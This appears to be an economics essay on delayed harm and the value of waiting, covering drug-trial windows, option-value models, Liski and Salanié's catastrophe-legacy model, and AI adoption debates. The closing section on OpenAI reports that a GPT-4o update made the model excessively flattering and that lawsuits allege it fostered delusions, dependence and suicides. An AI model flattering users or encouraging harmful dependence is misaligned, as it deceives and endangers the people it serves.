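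*Adaptive Weighting for Time-to-Event Continual Reassessment Method* proposes estimating the pattern of delays from the trial's own data. This can correct the weights within the window, but doctors still have to choose the window's length before they know the latency. Once a patient reaches the end of the window, the method counts them as safe. With a four-week window, it would have given full weight to all 24 patients in fialuridine's second trial, including the man who died four months after his last dose.

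The error can be large even when some harm appears within the observation window. If delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 months, only 39% of the eventual harm appears in the first six months. A dose that will eventually harm 64% of patients then seems to harm 25%, the target in the example.

A longer window reduces this error but slows the trial. If the window in the example were 12 months, three months without harm would give patient C a weight of only 0.25, so the doctors would need to observe patients longer before raising the dose.

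Past trials could help doctors choose, but many reports don't say when toxicities occurred. Yin and colleagues found 61 published trials that used TITE-CRM, and 35 of the reports did not give these times. In 33 of the trials, the researchers had assumed that toxicity was equally likely at any time in the window.

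## What waiting is worth when it may reveal harm

Doctors who choose an observation window have to weigh the harm a longer wait might reveal against the disadvantages of delay. In the 1970s economists worked out how to make this comparison for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that an irreversible act destroys the chance to use later information, a loss that ordinary accounting leaves out. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made a similar argument about a plan to build a ring road through public forests around Paris. Henry proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain outcome with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if the planner does not dislike risk.

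Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version, with a piece of land that its owner can develop now or later. An owner who develops it now can't change course when more evidence arrives, but one who waits can. The option value of waiting is

E[max(go ahead, hold back)] − max(E[go ahead], E[hold back])

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing without them. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns the facts can always ignore them. It is zero if waiting teaches nothing.

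Waiting is justified only if its option value exceeds the losses from the delay, so even a large option value may not be enough. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should avoid every irreversible act.

### A worked example

Suppose that a technology yields 30 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 20%. Nobody can undo full-scale use. Going ahead at once is worth, on average,

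0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4

The alternative is to take a small trial step and wait. The delay cuts the benefit from 30 to 27. If the technology is harmful, the harm shows during the wait with probability *q*, and nobody takes the full step. If no harm shows, the full step goes ahead. Assuming that the trial is too small to do much damage itself, the wait is worth

0.8 × 27 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 100 = 1.6 + 20q

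| Chance that the wait reveals the harm | Value of waiting | Compared with acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.6 | 17.6 better |
| 15% | 4.6 | 0.6 better |
| 0% | 1.6 | 2.4 worse |

Waiting has an option value of 20*q*, where *q* is the chance that the wait reveals the harm, but the delay loses 2.4 in value. Waiting is better than acting now if *q* is above 2.4/20, or 12%. If harm takes 12 months on average to appear, a two-month wait has about a 15% chance of revealing it, so the wait is only just worthwhile.

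If the chance of harm were 30%, acting at once would lose 9 on average, so nobody should do it. A trial could change that decision only if it had at least a 37% chance of revealing the harm. If a less informative trial found no harm, the risk would still be too high to go ahead.

### How latency changes the best wait

A longer wait reveals more but also costs more. Suppose that each month of delay takes 1.5 off the benefit, so that two months reduce it from 30 to 27 as before. If the time until someone recognises the harm is exponential with a mean of *m* months, a wait of *t* months is worth

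0.8 × (30 − 1.5t) − 20e^(−t/m)

| Mean time until someone recognises the harm | Best wait | Value of the best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.8 months | 19.4 |
| 2 months | 4.2 months | 16.5 |
| 6 months | 6.1 months | 9.4 |
| 12 months | 3.9 months | 4.9 |
| 24 months | None | 4.0 |

As harm takes longer to show, the best wait first lengthens and then shrinks. If the mean time for harm to show is more than about 17 months, any wait loses more than it gains, and the best choice on average is to go ahead at once, with a one in five chance of losing 100. Finding harm sooner would help. A developer who could cut the mean from 12 months to two, for example with better records or a test for early signs, would gain 11.6, nearly three times what the technology is worth without any wait.

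### Learning with time and learning from use

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information comes with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, in contrast to dependent learning, where the information comes only from development. An oil company may have to drill off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest plant while the forest is still standing.

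If only use reveals the harm, waiting without using the technology has no option value. The wait in the example was useful only because it followed a trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies that adopt AI, makes a similar distinction. A company that merely waits can still choose later, but unlike one that pays for a pilot, it learns nothing about using AI in its own business.

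The best first step then depends on how much development is needed to learn from it. Fisher and Hanemann discuss a 1984 model by Freeman in which any development, however small, reveals everything, so the best first step is either the smallest possible one or full development. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, assume instead that the chance of learning rises with the amount of development, as drilling deeper makes a company more likely to find out whether there is oil. In their model, the best first step is often to develop part of the land.

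Testing a new drug before anyone takes it can reveal some of its dangers but not all. Tests on pregnant rabbits could have exposed thalidomide's danger, but fialuridine's became clear only when patients took it.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the option value of waiting to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, after which some of the industries using it could not switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming, by the same Bayesian formula that applies when no harm appears during a wait after a risky step.

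An industry should adopt the new technology when the extra output it would gain in a year exceeds

(chance of a disaster that year) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (lasting loss if so)

Different industries pass this test at different times, so adoption should be gradual. In an illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, with an average wait of 20 years before it arrives. Half of the industries using the technology would be unable to give it up, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's output grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

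It can make sense to adopt a better technology more slowly, partly because its damage grows along with its capability. Also, when output grows nearly as fast as people discount the future, most of the benefit lies far ahead, so a short delay gives up little of it. But this does not hold for every industry. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's rule, the safest industry would adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18. The most dangerous industry would adopt the faster-growing technology after about 59 years and the slower-growing one after about 43.

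Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a company facing damage of five times its output counts only about 2.2 times its output. The last industry would then adopt the slower-growing technology after about 30 years instead of 43. They suggest taxing use of the technology, or banning it in the most dangerous industries until the risk of disaster is low enough.

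Acemoglu and Lensman's argument assumes that people can learn about a technology's risks without using it. With the slower-growing technology, no industry adopts it for the first 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20% to 9% because no disaster has happened. For thalidomide, an absence of reported harm would not have been evidence of safety if nobody had been taking the drug. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that people might learn more from early use than from waiting, or that early use might increase the risk.

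### Gans's case for faster adoption

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes that a technology's harm is discovered through its use. The model has two periods, and in the first a regulator decides what share of full use to allow. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals that share, rising from zero with no use to certainty with full use.

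Use yields a benefit *b*, and harmful use also does damage *D*, which is larger. The probability of harm is μ, and results in the second period count δ times as much as results in the first. If the regulator can withdraw the technology after bad news, moving from no use to full use in the first period brings a gain from learning of

δμ(D − b)

With *b* = 30 and *D* = 130, harmful use again loses 100 overall. If δ is 0.9 and the chance of harm is 20%, full use is worth 4 in the first period and 21.6 in the second, or 25.6 in total. A regulator who allows no use in the first period learns nothing and can expect only 3.6, all from the second period. The gain from learning is the difference between 21.6 and 3.6, or 18, and it is now a reason to allow use sooner.

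It can also justify trying a technology that looks like a bad bet. Without learning, the regulator should allow use only if the chance of harm is below *b*/*D*, which is 23% here. With learning, the limit rises to

(1 + δ)b / (D + δb)

or 36%.

If the regulator can't withdraw the technology, whatever share is in use in the first period stays in use. The best share for the first period is then

½ + (b − μD) / (2δμ(D − b))

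(Gans's January 2024 draft has algebra slips in both of these formulas; the versions here follow from the payoffs it sets out.) At a 20% chance of harm, the best first-period share is 61%. A regulator who would have allowed full use if there were nothing to learn holds back the rest to keep some choice for when the evidence arrives. At 25%, a regulator who would otherwise have refused allows 44% as an experiment. Above about 26%, the best first-period share is zero.

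Gans also finds that if a laboratory can detect the harm without anyone using the technology, there is no reason to hurry, and if adoption is irreversible there may be a reason to wait, as Acemoglu and Lensman found. Gans thinks laboratory tests suit products such as drugs better than technologies whose effects depend on how people respond. AI in schools, for example, might discourage students at first but give them better ways to learn later. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the study in Economic Policy, the journal that published it, concludes that if people can't learn about the harms during a pause, there is little reason to have one unless they are very worried.

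### What happens to Gans's result when harm is late

In Gans's model, any harm that use reveals comes to light before the regulator's next decision, but delayed harm may appear later. Suppose full use of a harmful technology has only a 15% chance of revealing the harm in time. At a 20% chance of harm, the gain from learning falls in proportion, from 18 to 2.7. The best share of use to allow in the first period changes as follows.

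| Chance of harm | Can the regulator withdraw it? | Best share if full use always reveals harm in time | Best share if full use reveals it 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | No | 61% | 100% |
| 25% | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | No | 44% | 0% |

When harm appears late, the decision depends almost entirely on the initial estimate of the risk. The regulator allows full use at once if the estimate is 20% and no use if it is 25%, whether or not the technology can be withdrawn later. Use produces too little evidence in time to act on, which undermines both Gans's argument for trying a doubtful technology and the argument for holding back part of a promising one. Few regulators could tell a 20% risk from a 25% one, so the estimate is a very uncomfortable basis for a decision.

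More use doesn't reveal harm sooner if the harm is slow to develop, as it was with asbestos. Faster adoption then only puts more people at risk before the first case appears.

Harm that appears late also makes withdrawal less effective, as it did for thalidomide. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, notes that reversibility is a matter of degree. A company may be able to withdraw a product completely but unable to reverse much of the harm.

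### When a small trial is enough

Gans's assumption that learning is proportional to use makes small trials look almost useless, because 5% of full use has only a 5% chance of revealing the harm. Many real trials have a much better chance. Suppose that 5% of full use were enough to reveal any harm in time, and that the regulator could withdraw the technology. At a 30% chance of harm, the small trial would be worth 18.5 and full use only 9.9. At 20%, full use would be worth more, 25.6 against 21.8, because the technology is worth using in the first period even if nobody learns anything. Gans's case for speed is therefore strongest when a technology already looks worthwhile and people can withdraw it. When a technology looks doubtful, a small trial may be a better way to learn than rapid adoption. Gans recommended small experiments of this kind in a 2024 article for Business & Finance.

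*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models how a limited release can reveal an AI system's risks. In the model, the first few users add a lot to the chance of learning about those risks, and later users add less. When the expected harm to society outweighs the benefit, the best first step is a beta test, a release to a limited group. Without regulation, a developer would release the system too widely, because it does not bear most of the harm to outsiders and tends to be more optimistic about the risks. Taxes can't fully correct this if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that the regulator either allow the release or require a beta test, and use the results of any test to decide whether a wider release should follow. They cite Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic announced in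 April 2026 for its Claude Mythos model, as an example of a limited release.

Their model allows long-run harm to differ from short-run harm, but in it the chance of learning from a test depends only on how many people take part. For delayed harm, the length of the test matters as well. In fialuridine's four-week trial, doctors would probably have learned less from doubling the number of patients than from doubling the length of treatment.

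### What delay costs

Suppose that the technology in the first example is a drug that would save 30 people if it is safe and kill 100 if it is not. If the drug is safe and waiting reduces the number it saves from 30 to 27, three people die because of the delay. Since there is an 80% chance that the drug is safe, the expected number of deaths from the delay is 2.4.

Each additional person who would die waiting for a safe drug raises the break-even chance of detection by four percentage points. If ten would die, the wait needs a 40% chance of revealing the harm. If more than 25 would die, waiting is not worthwhile even if it is certain to reveal the harm. Boys with SCID-X1 who had no matched donor were in roughly this position. For a sleeping pill such as thalidomide, waiting would have done far less harm.

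Deaths from delay are also easy to overlook. Investigators can often trace the people a drug has harmed, but they can rarely tell which patients would have lived if it had arrived sooner. A regulator who is blamed only for deaths the drug causes will tend to wait too long. One partial remedy is to let the people with the most to lose from waiting take the drug first, if they understand the risk, while healthier people wait for the results.

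Waiting, or the prospect of having to wait, may discourage people from developing new products. Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended, and Gans cites their study as a warning about how legal uncertainty can affect innovation. Some opportunities also disappear during a delay, and a company that waits may lose its market to a rival that does not.

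In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) estimates the cost of pausing advanced AI development to do safety research. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.) The pause helps developers make later models safer, as well as learn more about them. In one scenario, developers put safety research first, then follow their original development path about a year late, using their growing supply of computing power to continue the safety work. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. If safety research is more productive, a pause of 7.5 months can be enough, at a cost of 4.1% of the five-year value.

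These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan also separates the danger of developing a stronger model, which a pause postpones, from the danger of keeping an existing one in use, which a pause prolongs. A pause may also come too late if an earlier step has already set off a catastrophe, a possibility the economists Liski and Salanié have modelled.

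## A model of catastrophes that may already be under way

Someone deciding whether to take another risky step has usually taken several already, and one of them may have triggered a catastrophe that has not happened yet. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, forthcoming in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Liski and Salanié (2026) show how to estimate the chance of this from the record of past steps, and how that chance should affect the decision to take the next one.

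The first example is the Greenland ice sheet, which would raise the sea by about 7 metres if it all melted. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, and past some level of warming this feedback would keep the ice shrinking even if temperatures stopped rising. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold lies, but *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (2025) gives a range of 0.8 to 3.0 °C above the pre-industrial temperature. It also notes that many studies suggest the ice sheet is very close to its threshold or may already have reached it.

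Crossing the threshold for losing Greenland's ice would be hard to notice because the ice would melt so slowly. *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) describes a model in which 1.6 °C of warming commits the world to about 6 metres of sea-level rise from Greenland, although the ice could take millennia to melt. Liski and Salanié ask whether the world crossed the threshold in the 1970s or will reach it in the near future.

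The other example is a skater on a frozen lake. Skating further out is more enjoyable, but the ice is thinner there. At some point the ice cracks, which triggers the catastrophe, and some time later it breaks. The skater can turn back until it breaks, and the harm depends on how far they are from shore when it does.

### Triggering and occurrence

In the model, a planner controls a stock, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and benefits from increasing it. If the stock passes an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe that occurs after a random delay. The planner sees the catastrophe but never the trigger. Raising the stock to a new record therefore tests whether that level is safe, but the planner learns the result only later. Returning to a level already tried adds no new risk of triggering a catastrophe.

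Suppose that the planner has taken several steps. Before any of them, the chance that step *i* would be the one to cross the threshold was *fᵢ*, and the planner took that step *aᵢ* years ago. The delay is exponential with a mean of *m* years. The survival probability, the chance of getting this far without a catastrophe, is

p = (1 − Σfᵢ) + Σfᵢ·e^(−aᵢ/m)

The first part is the chance that no step crossed the threshold. The second is the chance that one did but the catastrophe has not yet occurred. The legacy of the past is the second part as a share of the total:

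π = Σfᵢ·e^(−aᵢ/m) / p

It is the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has yet occurred. Liski and Salanié let the stock change continuously, so they use an integral instead of a sum:

p(t) = 1 − F(M) + ∫ e^(−α(t − T(S))) dF(S)

π(t) = 1 − (1 − F(M)) / p(t)

Here *M* is the highest level the stock has reached by time *t*, *F(M)* is the prior chance that the threshold lies below *M*, *T(S)* is the time the stock first passed level *S*, and *α* is 1/*m*. The integral covers every possible threshold below *M*.

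Recent steps weigh more because their effects have had less time to appear. With a mean delay of two years, a step counts in full at first, 61% after one year, 14% after four and less than 1% after ten. If the planner takes no new steps and no catastrophe occurs, the legacy fades towards zero.

### The same three steps at different speeds

Suppose that the planner takes three steps, each with a 5% prior chance of being the trigger, and that the mean delay is two years. The table shows the situation just after the third step. The last column gives the legacy if no catastrophe has occurred.

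| Time between steps | Chance that the catastrophe has already occurred | Chance that it is still on its way | Legacy if none has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 year | 5.1% | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| 4 years | 9.2% | 5.8% | 6.4% |

For steps a year apart, the weights are 1, 0.61 and 0.37, which add up to 1.97. Multiplying that by 5% gives a 9.9% chance that a catastrophe is already under way. Adding the 85% chance that nothing has triggered one gives a survival probability of 94.9%. Given survival so far, the chance that a catastrophe is under way is 9.9 divided by 94.9, or 10.4%.

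The prior chance of triggering a catastrophe is 15% in every case. A planner who waits four years between steps has a much lower legacy, but only because more of the catastrophes have already happened by then.

Spacing out risky steps helps only if the planner can use the time to stop or to reduce the damage. Suppose a catastrophe does one unit of damage for each step taken before it occurs. With four years between steps, a catastrophe triggered by the first step would usually occur before the second, and the planner would then stop. The expected damage is 0.45 units if the planner takes all three steps at once, 0.38 if they are a year apart and 0.31 if they are four years apart. If a catastrophe does the same damage after one step as after three, spacing only postpones the harm.

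A planner with a low legacy was not necessarily careful, either. Someone who took all three steps at once and then waited eight years without a catastrophe would have a legacy of 0.3%, compared with 6.4% for someone who spread the steps over those eight years. The hasty planner took the same 15% risk and was lucky.

### What separates the two theorems

Liski and Salanié prove two theorems about what the planner should do next. Which one applies depends on how much the planner can reduce the damage by lowering the stock before the catastrophe occurs. They define the damage *D(Q)* as the loss from a catastrophe at stock level *Q*, compared with staying safely at *Q* for ever. *D′(Q)* is the extra damage from one more unit of stock.

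Someone who knew that a catastrophe was on its way could not trigger another, but a larger stock would make the damage worse. This person should aim for the level *Q_D*, where

marginal gain = k·D′(Q)

Someone who knew that no past step had triggered a catastrophe would worry instead about starting one. Let *h(Q)* be the chance that the next small unit of stock crosses the threshold, given that earlier ones did not. This person should go no further than *Q_E*, where

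marginal gain = k·h(Q)·D(Q)

The factor *k* = α/(α + δ), where δ is the planner's yearly discount rate, lowers the weight of damage that arrives late. Liski and Salanié (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, describe a planner in this position as living on "borrowed time". At a 5% discount rate, a mean delay of two years reduces the weight by 9%, and a mean delay of 34 years, about that of mesothelioma, reduces it by 63%. A slow catastrophe can therefore look acceptable just because of the discount rate, which is a poor reason to accept it if the damage is deaths.

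Which of the two theorems applies depends on which of the two levels is lower. *Q_E* is lower if h·D is larger than D′ at *Q_D*, which means the risk of starting a catastrophe matters more than the risk of making one worse. If D′ is larger, *Q_D* is lower.

### Where the damage cannot be reduced

If the water is equally deadly everywhere on the lake, a skater who suspects that the ice has already cracked gains nothing by turning back, and may as well enjoy the time left. Liski and Salanié (2020), in an early version of *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, give the example of an ecosystem that collapses after the total catch passes some limit. People lose the ecosystem whether they exceed the limit by a little or a lot.

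The first theorem covers cases like these, in which *Q_E* is below *Q_D* and the planner starts below both. The planner should never reduce the stock, and should stop increasing it somewhere between the two levels, where

marginal gain = k·[(1 − π)·h·D + π·D′]

A higher legacy gives more weight to D′, the smaller of the two losses, so the final stock is higher when the planner stops at a higher legacy.

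The three-step example shows how this works. Suppose that a fourth step would bring a gain of 1 and also has a 5% prior chance of being the trigger. A catastrophe costs 21 however many steps came before it, and the discount rate is 5%. If the first three steps did not cross the threshold, the chance that the fourth will is 5/85, or 5.9%. The expected loss from taking it is

(1 − π) × 0.91 × 5.9% × 21

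This comes to 1.05 if the first three steps were four years apart, 1.01 if they were a year apart and 0.95 if the planner took them all at once. The planner should take the fourth step only in the last case.

The reasoning is sound, but it means that having moved too fast in the past can justify continuing to do so. In Liski and Salanié's simplest climate example, if the legacy is above a critical level, the best policy is to emit as much as possible forever, which makes the catastrophe certain. People who profit from the next step have an obvious motive to say that it is too late and that nothing can reduce the damage, so they should have to prove both claims.

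### Where retreat reduces the damage

If falling through the ice is much less dangerous near the shore than far out, a skater who fears that the ice has cracked should head back. If the ice then holds for a while, the skater can be more confident that it never cracked, and can return to the same spot.

The second theorem covers this case, in which *Q_D* is below *Q_E*. If the planner has already raised the stock above *Q_E*, the stock should end at the highest level already tried and never exceed it. Otherwise it should end at *Q_E*. A high legacy can make it best to reduce the stock first, but it does not change the final level. The theorem assumes that the planner will not keep raising the stock until a catastrophe is certain. Liski and Salanié expect this assumption to hold if damage rises steeply enough with the stock.

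In a variant of the example, a catastrophe does 21 in damage, plus 2 for each step still in force. The planner can undo a step by giving back its gain of 1, and can regain the 1 by retaking the step later. If the catastrophe comes while a step is undone, the planner avoids 2 in damage but never regains the 1, so the net saving is 1. With a mean delay of two years, the chance of a catastrophe per year is about half the legacy. Putting off a gain of 1 for a year loses 5% of it. Undoing a step is therefore worthwhile as long as the legacy is above 10%.

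If the planner took the three steps at once, the best policy is to undo all of them immediately and retake them after about 11 months without a catastrophe. If they were a year apart, a retreat of about a month is enough, and if they were four years apart, the planner should stay put. (Liski and Salanié print a higher cut-off for a similar example. Theirs fits a choice between staying put and retreating for good, but a planner who can come back should retreat sooner.)

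### Lockdowns in a pandemic

Liski and Salanié apply both theorems to a pandemic. The stock is the number of people infected, and the catastrophe is a breakdown of the health system or the economy. In one calculation, they assume a breakdown would cut output by 5% and double the death rate. With no risk of a breakdown, the planner would let infections rise to 300. The planner would stop at 50 if sure that past infections had not triggered a breakdown, and at 110 if sure that they had. With a legacy of 50% at the stopping point, the formula gives about 73.

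In another calculation, a breakdown would cause far more deaths, and infections start at 230. The best policy begins with a complete lockdown. As time passes without a breakdown, the planner relaxes the lockdown and eventually lets infections return to 230. With a higher legacy, the lockdown lasts longer and infections return more slowly.

These results might help explain why similar countries chose different policies for Covid-19. Sweden was relatively lenient, while Finland and Norway acted early to suppress the virus. Liski and Salanié point out that Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, thought the virus was essentially uncontainable, which they interpret as a belief in a high legacy. Excess deaths over three years were comparable in these countries.

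This is a possible explanation, but the comparison can't test the model because nobody measured the governments' beliefs about the legacy, and a high legacy leads to leniency under the first theorem but a stricter lockdown under the second. The same belief could therefore have justified either policy.

### The older approaches

Economists had previously modelled catastrophes in two main ways. In one, the hazard-rate approach used by Clarke and Reed (1994) and Besley and Dixit (2019), a catastrophe can strike at any time, with a probability that depends only on the current stock. The planner can delay or soften it but learns nothing from having survived so far. In Liski and Salanié's terms, this is like a legacy that is always 100%.

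In the unknown-threshold approach, which goes back to Murray Kemp's 1976 problem of eating a cake of unknown size, the catastrophe occurs as soon as the stock crosses the threshold. If no catastrophe has occurred, every level tried so far is safe, so the legacy is always zero. Tsur and Zemel showed in 1994 that a planner may then do best to keep the stock where it is, across a range of stock levels, because going further is too risky and turning back gives up benefits for no gain in safety.

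For a planner who has just taken three steps at once, the correct probability that a catastrophe is coming is 15%. The hazard-rate approach implies that one is coming, and the unknown-threshold approach implies that none is. Liski and Salanié's stopping rule gives each approach's answer at that approach's own extreme, with an adjustment for the delay, and a weighted mixture of the two in between. Unlike many hazard-rate models, theirs does not let a planner postpone the catastrophe by reducing the stock.

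### Guillouët and Martimort's model

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, independently developed a similar model. In their model, crossing an unknown tipping point raises the yearly rate of catastrophe from zero to a fixed level. Nobody observes the crossing, and the catastrophe ends all further benefits. Because the rate is constant after the crossing, the delay before the catastrophe is exponentially distributed, so the survival probability has the same form as in Liski and Salanié's model.

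The paper compares two histories that lead to the same stock. In one, people acted heavily at first and then almost stopped, so any crossing of the threshold probably happened long ago, and survival is good evidence that it didn't happen. In the other, most of the increase is recent, so survival is almost no evidence against a crossing.

The stock can't fall in their model, so the planner can't reduce the damage by lowering it. While the tipping point may still lie ahead, the planner holds back to avoid crossing it. Going without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead, which strengthens the case for caution. As the stock approaches the highest level where the tipping point could be, the planner becomes almost certain of having passed it and stops holding back. This is much like the fatalism in Liski and Salanié's first theorem.

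### When the delay is not exponential

Liski and Salanié chose an exponential delay to keep the mathematics manageable. It lets the planner summarise the past in three numbers: the current stock, the highest stock so far and the survival probability. But this delay also makes a catastrophe most likely soon after the trigger, which is wrong for harms such as mesothelioma and thalidomide's birth defects.

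If a catastrophe never occurs in the first two and a half years after its trigger, three steps a year apart leave a legacy of 15%, the same as three steps at once, so the lower figure of 10.4% would be falsely reassuring.

The planner also needs to know the mean delay. Suppose it is equally likely to be two years or twenty. After three steps taken at once and ten years without a catastrophe, the legacy is 5.1%. A planner who was certain the mean was two years would put it at only 0.1%. A long period without a catastrophe may mean that none is coming, or just that this kind of catastrophe is slow.

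### When the delay depends on the threshold

The model also assumes that the delay does not depend on where the threshold is or how far the stock has passed it. In simulations of Greenland's ice sheet, the delay does depend on how far warming passes the threshold. Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues simulated the ice sheet with two computer models in *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (2023) and put the threshold between 1.7 and 2.3 °C of global warming. With 7 °C of extra summer warming in Greenland, the ice disappeared in less than 5,000 years in both models. With warming only just past the threshold, the ice sheet in one model had still not settled after 100,000 years.

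A step that barely crosses the threshold may take the longest to show its effect. The model would wrongly treat an old step of this kind as almost certainly safe. Reducing the stock could also slow the catastrophe, which is another reason to retreat.

Cooling the planet might prevent the catastrophe, although in Liski and Salanié's model a trigger cannot be undone. Bochow and colleagues found that if warming peaked in 2100 and fell to 1.5 °C or less by 2200, Greenland would add less than a metre to the sea level in the long run, however high the peak. A slower return could still temporarily raise the sea level by several metres. For Greenland, then, a high legacy is a reason to cool the planet within a few centuries, even for someone convinced that the world has already passed the threshold.

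### When several people take the steps

A single planner knows about every past step and decides every future one. If three companies instead each take one of the three steps on the same day, all of them face a legacy of 15%, though each may count only its own 5%. A company that stops is still exposed to the others' steps.

In an earlier version of their paper, Liski and Salanié modeled two countries and found that when one commits to stop emitting, the other may stop too, because it then has a better chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Usually, when countries share a resource, restraint by one tempts the other to take more.

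Competition can also change the timing of steps. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, model rivals who invest in a risky technology and learn the results after a delay. The rivals alternate between periods of falling investment and complete breaks, and the breaks disappear if results arrive quickly enough. The model describes a race to innovate and includes no catastrophe, but it suggests that rivals may sometimes choose to pause and wait for results.

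In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) consider a government run by a series of officials who each ignore what past survival has shown. These officials tend to act too aggressively at first. A cap on early actions can help if they are too pessimistic about having crossed the tipping point. If they are too optimistic, they may be too cautious and may need a minimum level of action instead.

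In Guillouet and Martimort (2024), an earlier version of *Acting in the Darkness*, a different kind of ignorance makes officials too cautious. They see the current stock but can't tell whether their predecessors departed from the expected path, so they act less than a fully informed planner would. Simulations suggested that the loss was small. Good records of when people took each step would help in both cases, since nobody can calculate the legacy without them.

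### When there are early signs

The planner in the model gets no partial warnings, such as a few early cases of an illness. A real skater might hear the ice crack, and would then know that the legacy was 100%. There may also be warnings in Greenland, where Bochow and colleagues cite ice cores from the central-western part of the ice sheet that show possible precursors of a critical transition. *A topographically controlled tipping point for complete Greenland ice sheet melt* (2025) finds that nearly complete melting begins when the edge of the ice in the central west pulls away from high coastal ground, so researchers know where to look for warnings.

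A search for early signs can replace years of waiting. Suppose a test detects 80% of the catastrophes already under way and never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that a catastrophe is under way falls immediately from 15% to 3.4%. With a mean delay of two years, the planner would need more than three years without a catastrophe to be equally confident. If the test does find something, the planner can retreat while there is still time.

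## GPT-4o: one fault found in days, other harms alleged months later

AI companies learn about many of a new model's risks from people who are already using it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its version of this iterative deployment: it releases a model, studies how people use it, corrects what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next one. Gans modelled this kind of learning from use, which depends on harm appearing in time for the company to respond.

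OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and people have blamed the model for both fast and slow harm. An update in April 2025 made it excessively flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update after four days. Lawsuits also allege that the model caused delusions, emotional dependence and suicides over months. OpenAI's main response to that kind of harm came in October 2025, seventeen months after the model's release.

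### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the rest over nine months. The first version had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed at intervals of about three months.

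OpenAI used the intervals to look for harm. It watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and gave outside researchers early access to the larger versions. In August it said it planned to release the largest version in a few months, though a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million version could change this. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But at Cornell, people rated the credibility of text from the largest version at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version before it, so the last step seemed to add little risk. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and went ahead with the release.

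This was weak evidence of safety. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that the most capable attackers, such as governments, are also the hardest to observe. OpenAI also could not have withdrawn GPT-2 if misuse had appeared later, because it had published the model for anyone to download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged releases have no standard interval, and that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer may also lose control of the schedule. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the model leaked 12 days after the first stage.

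OpenAI later came to see its treatment of GPT-2 as overcautious. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to arrive in a sudden leap. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and that small steps also give society time to adapt.

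Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reports his concern that OpenAI was moving towards releasing models unless there was indisputable evidence of immediate danger. That would be a poor rule for delayed harm, because the evidence comes after the decision to release.

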